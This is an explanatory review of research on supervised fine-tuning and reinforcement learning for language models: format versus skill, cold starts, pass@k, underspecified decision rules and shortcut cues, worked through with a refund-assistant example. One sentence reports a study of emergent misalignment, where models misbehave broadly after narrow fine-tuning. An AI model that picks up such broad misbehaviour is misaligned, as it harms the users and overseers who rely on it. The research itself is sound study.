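They built three kinds of program. The first contained a compressed prompt, the second contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them when it ran, and the third contained a small set of new weights. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths and new weights at the longest. Earlier arguments for the hypothesis had pointed to how few examples, how few weights or how short a prompt a model needed, and measuring program length puts them on one scale.

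On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Olmo3-32B reached 72.2 per cent with a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph). The three models in the study had scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without any adaptation, so this short program added more than 40 points. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) reached 78.4 per cent, about six points higher, and much longer ones barely improved on that.

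Other cases needed larger programs. The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Post-training, which here means all tuning after pretraining, greatly reduced the program size needed for strong performance. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score before post-training, but afterwards going beyond 10,000 bits barely changed the score. The developers had included GSM8K training problems in post-training, which may account for some of the reduction.

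But a short program can contain more than format. The refund rule fits in one sentence, and the number 30 takes five bits to write in binary. An assistant with that sentence in its prompt could apply the rule at once, so the task has low complexity by this measure. But the measure leaves out the work of finding the program. A developer who has only the staff's replies might need thousands of them to recover the number 30. The hypothesis can therefore hold in this precise form even where SFT fails to teach a decision rule.

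### Tasks that keep improving with more data

If fine-tuning only taught format, performance should level off after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. (The pattern cannot last forever, since no score can pass 100 per cent.)

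They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors were still falling at 1,000 examples and beyond. They report that total errors tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors, with an r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics, but this difference means little because they compared only four models.

In one experiment, they trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples, which teach general chat style, and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA model got 14.7 per cent of test problems right, and the mathematics model got 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answer was better, it preferred the LIMA model's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on this judge to choose a model for mathematics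 would have picked the less accurate one. But on multi-step questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model's answers, by 57 per cent to 20.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition includes the target score for this reason. A few hundred bytes may get a model to 72 per cent, while a higher target may need far more information. On that reading, the two sets of results are compatible, and both sides accept that models learn format quickly and that the last points of accuracy take more data. They still disagree about whether the additional data gives the model a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. A rising test score is consistent with either. Other work also suggests that reasoning involves more than format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compares token patterns and concludes that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier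 findings implied, and *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) attributes form to a small SFT stage and improvements in reasoning to the RL that follows.

### Copying ChatGPT

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and announced that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

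The tuned model imitated ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT used a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13 per cent of the time and the tuned model 81 per cent, close to the 83 per cent for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The model picked up an authoritative tone even faster, with the share of answers using it rising from 57 to 99 per cent within the first 20 million tokens. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the tuned model wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

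Factual accuracy fell, however. On Natural Questions, which asks for short facts, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on the conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues also trained the model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of that test, and its score rose to 27. Imitating a stronger model on one narrow task worked much better than imitating it in general.

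Both changes may be partly due to the form of the answers. The test gives credit only for an exact match. The conversations taught the model to write at length, so it could have lost points by putting a correct name inside a paragraph. The 6,000 examples had answers of a few words, so training on them could have raised the score by teaching the model to give the name alone. It is harder to explain this way why results on coding and general-knowledge tests also did not improve with more conversations. The team's explanation is that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had, and that a comparatively tiny set of answers could not make up the difference. Accuracy did improve with larger base models.

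### Ten worked solutions

When a base model already has the skill, learning the form of an answer can raise its scores a great deal. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already strong in mathematics, on ten examples at a time. They then corrupted the examples in different ways and averaged the results over five mathematics tests.

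| Ten examples used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.76 |
| Worked solutions with correct answers | 64.04 |
| Worked solutions with incorrect answers | 62.58 |
| Worked solutions with the steps disrupted | 52.36 |
| Worked solutions with garbled characters | 51.62 |
| Reasoning that does not match the solution | 46.74 |
| Final answers only | 8.30 |

Ten examples cannot teach much mathematics, and examples with correct answers raised the score by only 1.5 points more than examples with incorrect ones. The gain was also stable across different random sets of ten examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from imitating the format of a step-by-step solution.

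Unlike a greeting, however, their "format" affects how the model reaches its answer, because a model that writes out its steps can use each one to calculate the next. If it has learned to give only the final answer, it must produce that answer at once, which is probably why the last row is so far below the original score. The content of the steps mattered too, since disrupting or garbling them lowered the score by around 12 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, training on mismatched reasoning lowered the model's score from 54.2 to 48.4.

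The ten examples therefore seem to have brought out a skill the model already had. Experiments with other base models fit this explanation, since weaker models did not benefit from the same format and stronger ones gained less. Putting two worked examples in the prompt was no substitute for training on them. It raised the score on olympiad problems from 16.6 to 29.8 but cut the score on GSM8K from 57.7 to 28.1. Lin and colleagues had much more success with prompts, but they wanted conversational answers, where style matters more.

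### Borrowing another model's way of reasoning

Learning the form of an answer can also weaken a skill. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on other models' replies to everyday chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The models mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Several became much worse at competition mathematics, especially harder problems, which need long chains of reasoning. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

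A weak teacher was only part of the explanation, because Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. The researchers think the Qwen models picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning, including its typical phrases, steps and checks, and reasoned badly in it. For instance, Qwen models normally set out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but stopped after training on replies from a small Llama model. Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers, which have no reasoning style to copy, harmed them much less.

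The lost ability was usually easy to recover. Training the affected models on a small number of chat replies they had written before the change typically restored most of the mathematics scores, even though the replies were unrelated to the test problems. Starting an answer with some of the original model's text also helped. In another experiment, a model learned to use the borrowed style in only one of two modes named in the prompt, and its scores fell only in that mode.

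The models did not always recover fully. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model remained somewhat impaired when the researchers retrained all its weights instead of using LoRA. When they gave a Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, it came closer to its original success rate but did not reach it.

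## Supervised fine-tuning as the starting point for reinforcement learning

RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. The software that grades the attempts must also be able to parse them. Developers therefore often run a short SFT stage first, to get well-formed attempts and at least a few successes. Experiments appear to give conflicting results on whether the demonstrations in that stage need to be correct.

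### One step of reinforcement learning

After SFT, the model writes several outputs for a prompt, software grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model. Developers repeat this cycle thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, gives typical settings. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each answer could earn one reward for being correct and another for putting its reasoning and result between the required markers. Software checked correctness by comparing mathematical results with known answers and running code against tests.

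The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares answers to the same question. If answer i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one update.

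Suppose the refund assistant earns a reward of 1 for a tool call that the payment software accepts and that gives the right outcome, and 0 for anything else. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with mathematics problems in which RL might take a model from 10 per cent correct to 80 per cent, but a model that starts at zero makes no progress.

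Bad formatting can keep a capable model's success rate near zero. If the assistant chooses the right outcome half the time but only 2 per cent of its calls are well formed, about 1 per cent of its attempts earn a reward. In that case, 85 per cent of groups contain no successes. SFT that raises the share of well-formed calls to 98 per cent, without improving any decisions, raises the success rate to 49 per cent. Nearly every group then contains both successes and failures to compare.

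RL can also give the decision far more weight than SFT does. In SFT, the decision was one of 60 tokens in the refund reply, but in RL the whole reward can depend on it. Someone has to define the right outcome for the grader, either by writing down the rule or by using the outcomes that staff recorded. If the grader checks only the syntax of the call, RL will reinforce wrong refunds as readily as right ones.

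RL does not reliably fix bad formatting by itself. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that during RL on search tasks without prior SFT, the share of validly formatted outputs fell and the model hit the length limit more often.

### DeepSeek-R1's cold start

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a base model using RL without SFT, with a prompt that explained the required layout. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. So SFT is not always necessary, at least when the base model is strong enough to earn some rewards from the start. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, told Science News that if the correct answer is already among a model's 15 most probable guesses, RL can make it the most probable one.

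The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore ran a small round of SFT before RL, called a cold start, on several thousand long examples of reasoning in a conversational style. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the cold start was meant to make early RL training more stable.

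| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 after RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Final R1, after more SFT and RL | 79.8% | 83.3% |

After the cold start, R1 was 25 points ahead of R1-Zero on instruction following but behind it on AIME. RL on reasoning then raised R1's AIME score by 15 points but barely changed its instruction following. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, even the final R1 scored 78.8 per cent, against 88.1 for R1-Zero. The cold start may not be the cause of that gap, because DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

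### Eight wrong sums

If a cold start mainly teaches the layout, its content might not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. From 601 wrong solutions that the model wrote in a trial run, they identified six common kinds of error, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then inserted these errors into correct solutions and recalculated the later steps to match.

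They used six kinds of error and put each in either the first or last equation. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong, and tried ten shares of corrupted examples, from 10 to 100 per cent. This gave 360 corrupted datasets, plus a clean one. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each, then trained every copy with the same RL on uncorrupted GSM8K problems.

After SFT alone, average accuracy fell from 43.61 per cent with clean data to 13.80 per cent when every example was corrupted. After RL, it was about 60 per cent at every level of corruption, within half a point of the result with clean data. The worst dataset left the model with almost no correct answers after SFT, 43.57 points below the clean version, but RL narrowed the gap to 1.83 points. The model must still have produced enough correct answers for RL to reinforce.

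Misra and colleagues then removed nearly all the content. Each "form-only" example had a simple sum, one line of reasoning and an answer, in the required layout. In the incorrect version, the answer given for 655 plus 115 might be 26.

| SFT before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight form-only examples, correct | 60.93% |
| Eight form-only examples, incorrect | 69.30% |

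Eight wrong sums therefore prepared the model for RL better than thousands of correct solutions. They also beat eight correct sums by more than eight points, but there is no obvious reason why they should, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. The broader advantage of form-only examples is better supported, because nearly all the sets the researchers tried, with 8 to 256 examples, correct and incorrect, led to better results than any of the 361 GSM8K datasets. Misra and colleagues suggest that longer training on detailed solutions narrowed the range of methods the model tried during RL.

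The low score without SFT also reflects how accuracy was measured. The grader accepted an answer only if it followed an exact pattern, so a correct result in the wrong layout counted as a failure. The scores are also pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. With 32 attempts, the model without SFT solved 80.1 per cent of the problems, and the other starting points scored less than 10 points higher. It could evidently solve most of the problems, but not reliably in a form the grader accepted.

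These results come from one small model and one dataset of fairly easy problems. OLMo-2-1B already solved 22 per cent of them in a single attempt before any of this training, so RL had correct answers to reinforce. The experiment doesn't show that eight wrong examples would prepare a model for a task it cannot yet do at all.

### Actions that disappear

SFT can also make RL harder by removing options. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues study this in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), which is mainly about robots. They define action coverage by comparing how often the demonstrator and the trained policy take each action. With q for the demonstrator's probabilities and p for the policy's, coverage at level γ requires that, for every action a in every situation s,

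p(a | s) ≥ γ · q(a | s)

If the demonstrator takes an action 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.5, the policy must take it at least 5 per cent of the time. With a smaller γ, RL may need more attempts, by a factor of up to 1/γ, before the policy takes the action.

Suppose the shop's staff had a third option for damaged goods, asking for a photograph, and used it on one request in 20. A file of 20 such requests has a 36 per cent chance of containing no example of it. A policy that copies the frequencies in a file without one will never ask for a photograph, so RL will have no evidence of whether asking would have helped. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can happen with standard behavioural cloning. In the cases they construct, a policy cloned from too few demonstrations has at least an even chance of lacking an action that it needs to match the demonstrator and cannot gain through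 practice.

Adding random actions everywhere would restore coverage but also introduce mistakes where the demonstrations are clear. Their alternative adds variety only where there is little data. In the simplest version, it mixes the cloned policy with a second policy, which adds 1 to each action's count before calculating frequencies. With three possible actions and 20 examples, the second policy would give the missing action a probability of 1/23, or about 4 per cent. With 2,000 examples and that action still missing, the probability would fall to about 0.05 per cent.

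On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time before further training, about the same as the 22.2 per cent for ordinary cloning. The researchers then used 2,000 practice runs to train a scoring function, which chose the best of several actions the policy proposed. Success rose to 63.4 per cent with their method and to 36.3 per cent with ordinary cloning. When a real robot arm learned to put a toy corn cob in a pot, its successes out of 20 attempts rose from 7 to 13 with their method and from 3 to 5 with ordinary cloning.

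The proof applies to policies that can give an action a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax never does. A language model can still make an action so rare that it doesn't appear in any group of 16 attempts. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their method would help language models.

### Tool use that RL removes

An option can also disappear during RL itself, because the model learned to use it badly. In *PRIOR* (2026), Hu, Lee and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to use a tool that enlarges part of an image and one that runs code. They built three SFT sets of 2,000 demonstrations each, with similar total lengths. The sets differed in how many tool calls each tool-using demonstration contained, and so in how much reasoning came before each call. They then applied the same RL after each version of SFT, rewarding only correct final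 answers.

| Calls per demonstration | Reasoning before each call | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL | Tool use after SFT | Tool use after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 tokens | 59.34% | 67.67% | 67.72% | 75.04% |
| 2 or 3 | 302 tokens | 47.43% | 67.66% | 58.50% | 20.82% |
| 4 or more | 161 tokens | 43.45% | 66.24% | 50.60% | 5.38% |

All three models ended with similar accuracy, but the one trained on the most tool calls had almost stopped using tools. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of RL. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts and D the accuracy of attempts without one. Then tool use changes at the rate

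dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes tool calls more frequent if attempts with tools are more accurate than attempts without them, and rarer if they are less accurate. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the set of demonstrations with four or more tool calls, the model scored 63.52 per cent with tools switched off and 43.45 per cent with them on. RL could therefore improve the score quickly by making calls rarer, without first teaching the model to make better ones.

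To test whether the reasoning mattered, the team took the demonstrations with four or more calls and kept those with the most reasoning per call. These made up about a quarter of the text, so the team repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. Accuracy after RL rose from 66.24 to 69.75 per cent. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.39, so the mix of examples explains much of the gain. In a more direct test, the team cut about half the reasoning before each call in one set of demonstrations and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from 67.92 to 65.85 per cent.

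Filtering improved the quality of tool use more clearly than its frequency. Switching the tools on raised accuracy by 1.18 points for the model trained on the filtered set, but lowered it by 2.66 points for the model trained on the unfiltered set. Another AI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged samples of the calls on two of the tests. It found that the filtered model used the results of its code correctly in 71.3 per cent of cases on one test, up from 41.9, and 84.2 per cent on the other, up from 58.5. The filtered model's decisions about whether to make a first call were better justified on one test but worse on the other. So the extra reasoning helped the model make and use calls, but did not consistently teach it when a call was needed.

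These results are compatible with those of Misra and colleagues. In both experiments, RL nearly erased large differences in accuracy between the fine-tuned models. Hu and colleagues also measured how the models reached their answers, and the demonstrations still affected this after RL. On GSM8K, even the model fine-tuned on corrupted examples produced some correct solutions for RL to reinforce, and it had no optional tool to abandon. The content of the demonstrations matters more when SFT makes a useful action too rare to sample, or teaches the model to perform it so badly that avoiding it earns more reward.

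SFT before RL also matters when the base model lacks the skill. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that if a model gets no useful rewards on hard problems, SFT can supply abilities that are hard to discover through RL. In that case, the demonstrations need to show how to do the task as well as how to lay out the answer.

### Why a higher score after SFT can mislead

Developers often choose the fine-tuned model with the highest test score for RL, but models with the same score can differ in how much they learn from it. Suppose two models are each correct on half of their attempts. The first solves every problem half the time, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. During RL, the first model can learn from every problem, but the second can learn from none because its attempts at any given problem all earn the same reward.

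Measuring pass@k for a large k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, separates the two. With n recorded attempts at a problem, c of them correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.46. For 16 attempts, the first model would have a pass@16 of nearly 100 per cent and the second would stay at 50.

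Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. In one group of Llama3-8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after RL. One cause of the mismatch was repetition, since eight passes over the same examples gave a better SFT score than two but a worse model after RL. Another was the choice of examples. Models trained on short solutions close to their own writing learned quickly, but then gained less from RL than models trained on solutions of varied length.

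Pass@64 was a much better predictor. When the SFT datasets differed, using it raised the correlation between the models' predicted and actual rankings from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama3-8B and from 0.70 to 0.98 for Mistral-NeMo-12B. For models trained on the same dataset, the loss on held-out examples also worked well, because it eventually rises when a model has trained too long.

Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores before and after RL, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because RL had brought all 361 of their models to nearly the same accuracy, leaving little variation to predict.

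Even pass@k can fail to predict performance after RL when developers change the loss instead of the data. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several weighted losses on logic puzzles. For one Qwen3 model, the loss that gave the best score after SFT gave the worst after RL, and pass@k did not always rank the methods correctly either. They attribute this to demonstrations that continue in ways the model never would, since RL will rarely revisit those situations.

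Their remedy, PEAR, weights each token based on the rest of the demonstration. If the demonstrator had a 0.72 chance of writing the next few tokens and the model has a 0.01 chance, the weight is 0.01/0.72, or about 0.014. In the token-level version, the token's own probability doesn't affect its weight. An unexpected "escalated" in a refund reply could keep a high weight as long as the model assigns a high probability to the words that follow, whereas dynamic fine-tuning would give it a low one. On the puzzles, PEAR raised one model's accuracy after RL from 13.1 to 38.3 per cent. But PEAR needs the demonstrator's probabilities, which nobody has for human staff, so developers would have to estimate them with another model.

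Several passes over the same data can narrow exploration. If the model becomes certain about the demonstrator's arbitrary choices, its attempts at a problem are more alike, and RL has fewer differences to learn from. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes leaving tokens out of the SFT loss if the model is very uncertain about them or they are far from what it would write, which led to better results on mathematics after RL. In the refund data, the same mask might well exclude the decision token from the loss, leaving the decision entirely to RL and its grader.

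*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that making the model less certain about every token disturbs names and numbers, where there is usually one right token, and can make the model forget facts. Restricting the change to the most uncertain fifth of tokens preserved knowledge much better.

There is also evidence that heavy SFT can be harmless. In an experiment in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL worked poorly after 1,000 steps of SFT, when the training loss was still about 0.44, and much better after 2,000, when it had fallen to 0.16. After 4,000 steps the model had nearly memorized its training data, with a loss of 0.0004, but RL worked about as well as it had after 2,000.

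## Why correct examples can leave the decision rule open

A model can reproduce every demonstration correctly and still follow the wrong rule. The loss compares the model with the demonstrator only in the situations the demonstrations contain. Usually, many rules produce the same behavior in those situations, so they have the same loss however much they differ elsewhere. Which one the model learns depends partly on its tendencies before fine-tuning and partly on chance. Nobody can tell which rule it learned until a case comes up where the rules produce different behavior.

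When correct examples leave the decision rule open, machine-learning researchers call the problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many models with similar expected error. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data unlike the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it by the number of ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions on such data.

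### Fifty cutoffs with the same loss

Suppose the oldest purchase that staff approved in the refund file was 10 days old, the newest one they escalated was 60 days old, and no request falls in between. A model could approve everything up to any cutoff from day 10 to day 59. All 50 cutoffs give the right outcome for every request in the file, so the loss provides no basis for choosing day 30 over the others. Testing the model on requests held back from the same file doesn't show which cutoff it learned, because those requests also fall outside the gap.

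More requests of the usual kind don't narrow down the cutoff, because approving a request about a five-day-old kettle is correct under all 50 possible cutoffs. The file establishes a 30-day cutoff only if it contains a purchase exactly 30 days old that staff approved and one exactly 31 days old that they escalated. If one request in 100 falls in the gap, and those requests are spread evenly over its 49 days, the shop will handle about 7,350 requests on average before it has both examples.

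A developer who can ask the staff to decide invented requests needs only six, if each one splits the remaining cutoffs roughly in half.

| Age of the purchase | Staff's decision | Last day of approval could be | Cutoffs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before asking) | – | 10 to 59 | 50 |
| 35 days | Escalate | 10 to 34 | 25 |
| 22 days | Approve | 22 to 34 | 13 |
| 28 days | Approve | 28 to 34 | 7 |
| 31 days | Escalate | 28 to 30 | 3 |
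| 29 days | Approve | 29 or 30 | 2 |
| 30 days | Approve | 30 | 1 |

Halving a range of 50 days six times leaves 50/2⁶, or 0.78 of a day. If all the cutoffs are equally likely initially, each question gives close to one bit of information, while the five-day-old kettle gives none. Six answers are enough in principle to identify the cutoff, but a language model may need many requests of each age to learn it, because each decision contributes so little to the loss.

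The calculation also assumes that the rule has a single cutoff. Without that assumption, staff might approve any combination of the 49 unseen ages, so 2⁴⁹ rules (about 563 trillion) fit the file, and each new case reveals the decision only for its own age. A learner can therefore generalize only if it has a preference that doesn't come from the data, such as one for rules with a single cutoff.

### Sixteen rules from four combinations

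Even if the file covers every age, its examples can fit more than one rule because the prompt contains other facts. Suppose each request also records whether the customer has a receipt and whether the item was on sale. Together with whether the purchase is old, these yes/no facts make eight combinations. The file contains only four of them, and every customer in it with an old purchase had lost the receipt.

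| Bought within 30 days | Receipt | On sale | Staff's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Escalate |
| No | No | No | Escalate |

Each of the four missing combinations could be approved or refused, so 2⁴, or 16, rules fit the examples. One is to approve recent purchases, which is what the staff do. Another is to approve anything with a receipt. A model could also require both conditions, or accept either. A thousand more requests with the combinations already shown would not rule out any of the 16.

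A contrast pair is two cases that differ in one relevant fact and call for different actions. For example, staff might approve a recent full-price purchase with a receipt but escalate an old full-price purchase with a receipt. The receipt can't explain the different outcomes, because both customers have one. The pair rules out eight of the 16 rules, including the one that approves anything with a receipt. To find out whether a recent purchase also needs a receipt, the developer needs an example of a recent purchase without one.

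A simple model shows how such a pair directs learning. Let x list the three facts as ones and zeros, and let the model approve with probability p, calculated from a weighted sum of the facts. One step of training on log loss then changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − p) · x for an approved request, and −p · x for an escalated one.

If p is 0.5 for both members of a pair, the two changes to the weights add up to 0.5 · (x₁ − x₂). For the contrast pair, x₁ is (1, 1, 0) and x₂ is (0, 1, 0), so only the weight on age changes. For two typical requests, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), the weights on age and receipt rise by the same amount. The model then relies equally on both and has no reliable basis for deciding on an old purchase with a receipt. Language model training has the same difficulty separating two cues that always occur together, though a language model doesn't combine facts this simply.

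Someone must suspect that receipts matter before building a pair of examples that differ only in whether there is a receipt. Covering every combination of facts instead would require many examples, since ten yes/no facts already make 1,024 combinations. If the prompts omit the deciding fact, no pair of examples can show its effect.

### What picks among the rules

A language model's training data probably includes many shops' return policies, and the model may favour 30 days because that is a common limit. This bias would mislead it in a shop that allows 21 days. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested for such biases by giving GPT-3 models labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models were strongly biased towards using a text's sentiment rather than features such as punctuation. Instructions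 and meaningful label names could often shift a bias, but strong biases were hard to override. The examples were in the prompt, so the models showed these biases without any change to their weights.

Yang and Park (2026) also provide evidence from fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, they pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, so each model had to work out their relative positions from the statements. The models differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights and data order.

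Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new examples of this kind, the median model got 89 per cent right. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and models that failed on these had fitted the training task as well as models that succeeded. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another and did not help in choosing a model that would generalize. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized best.

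The difference came from the internal map each model had formed before fine-tuning. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17 to 90 per cent, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17. Training two of the worst models to match a good model's internal activations raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent, but training them to match its outputs did not help. These are tiny models in an artificial world, but matching activations also improved generalization in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small models trained on ordinary text.

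Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a related pattern in models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Activations on test questions before that fine-tuning could predict how well the models would behave on those questions afterwards.

Chance during fine-tuning also affects which rule a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples. On new examples similar to the training ones, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On sentences that swapped subject and object, scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. A copy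 with the lowest score would wrongly predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", apparently because the two sentences share all their words.

Yang and Park saw much less variation when they repeated fine-tuning on the same pretrained model, except in models of middling ability. BERT may have been one of those models for this task. Either way, a developer who trains one model and tests it only on data like its training data can't tell which rule it has learned.

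### Testing with pairs

Contrast pairs can show which rule a model has learned, if the developer keeps them out of the training data. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes having experts make small edits to test cases so that the correct answer changes. The edited cases are close to the originals but on the other side of the decision boundary.

Scoring whole pairs is stricter than scoring single cases. In a set of contrast pairs, an assistant that approves everything gets half the cases right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. An assistant with its cutoff at day 45 passes a pair of 10 and 60 days but fails a pair of 30 and 31 days.

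A failed pair shows that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place. A passed pair is weaker evidence, because experts can test only a few points along the boundary and may overlook the fact the model uses. *Contrast Sets* therefore treats the score as an upper limit on how well the model's boundary matches the true one. Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as politeness, test for the opposite fault, a decision that changes when it shouldn't.

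### Brake lights and copycats

Pomerleau's van followed a ditch because the ditch called for the same steering as the road. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it accompanies the right action in the demonstrations but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the demonstrations by braking when the light is on, but when the network drives, the light stays off until something else makes the car brake. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to look for pedestrians instead.

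Refund records could also contain a clue that, like the brake light, results from the decision. If the shop exported each record after staff had handled the request, the record might name the team in charge, which changes to "supervisors" when someone escalates the request. A model could predict every escalation in those records from that field, then go wrong on new requests, where nobody has filled it in yet.

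De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In one condition, they added the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input, displaying it in the games as a small number on the screen. In the other, they gave the network random noise or the unmarked image instead. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the networks given the previous action played worse despite having lower loss on held-out demonstrations.

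De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's experiment on driving in a realistic video game. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than networks without it, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when driving, the networks given the path covered an average distance of 145, compared with 269 for the others, and had about twice as many collisions.

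De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to test which facts in the input drive the demonstrator's actions. With n separate facts, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. They trained one network that could act on any subset, then tried different subsets in the game and kept those that earned the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert what to do where different subsets led to different actions also helped on those two tasks, but not in the Atari games. Both approaches need information from outside the original demonstrations, as the six questions about the cutoff did.

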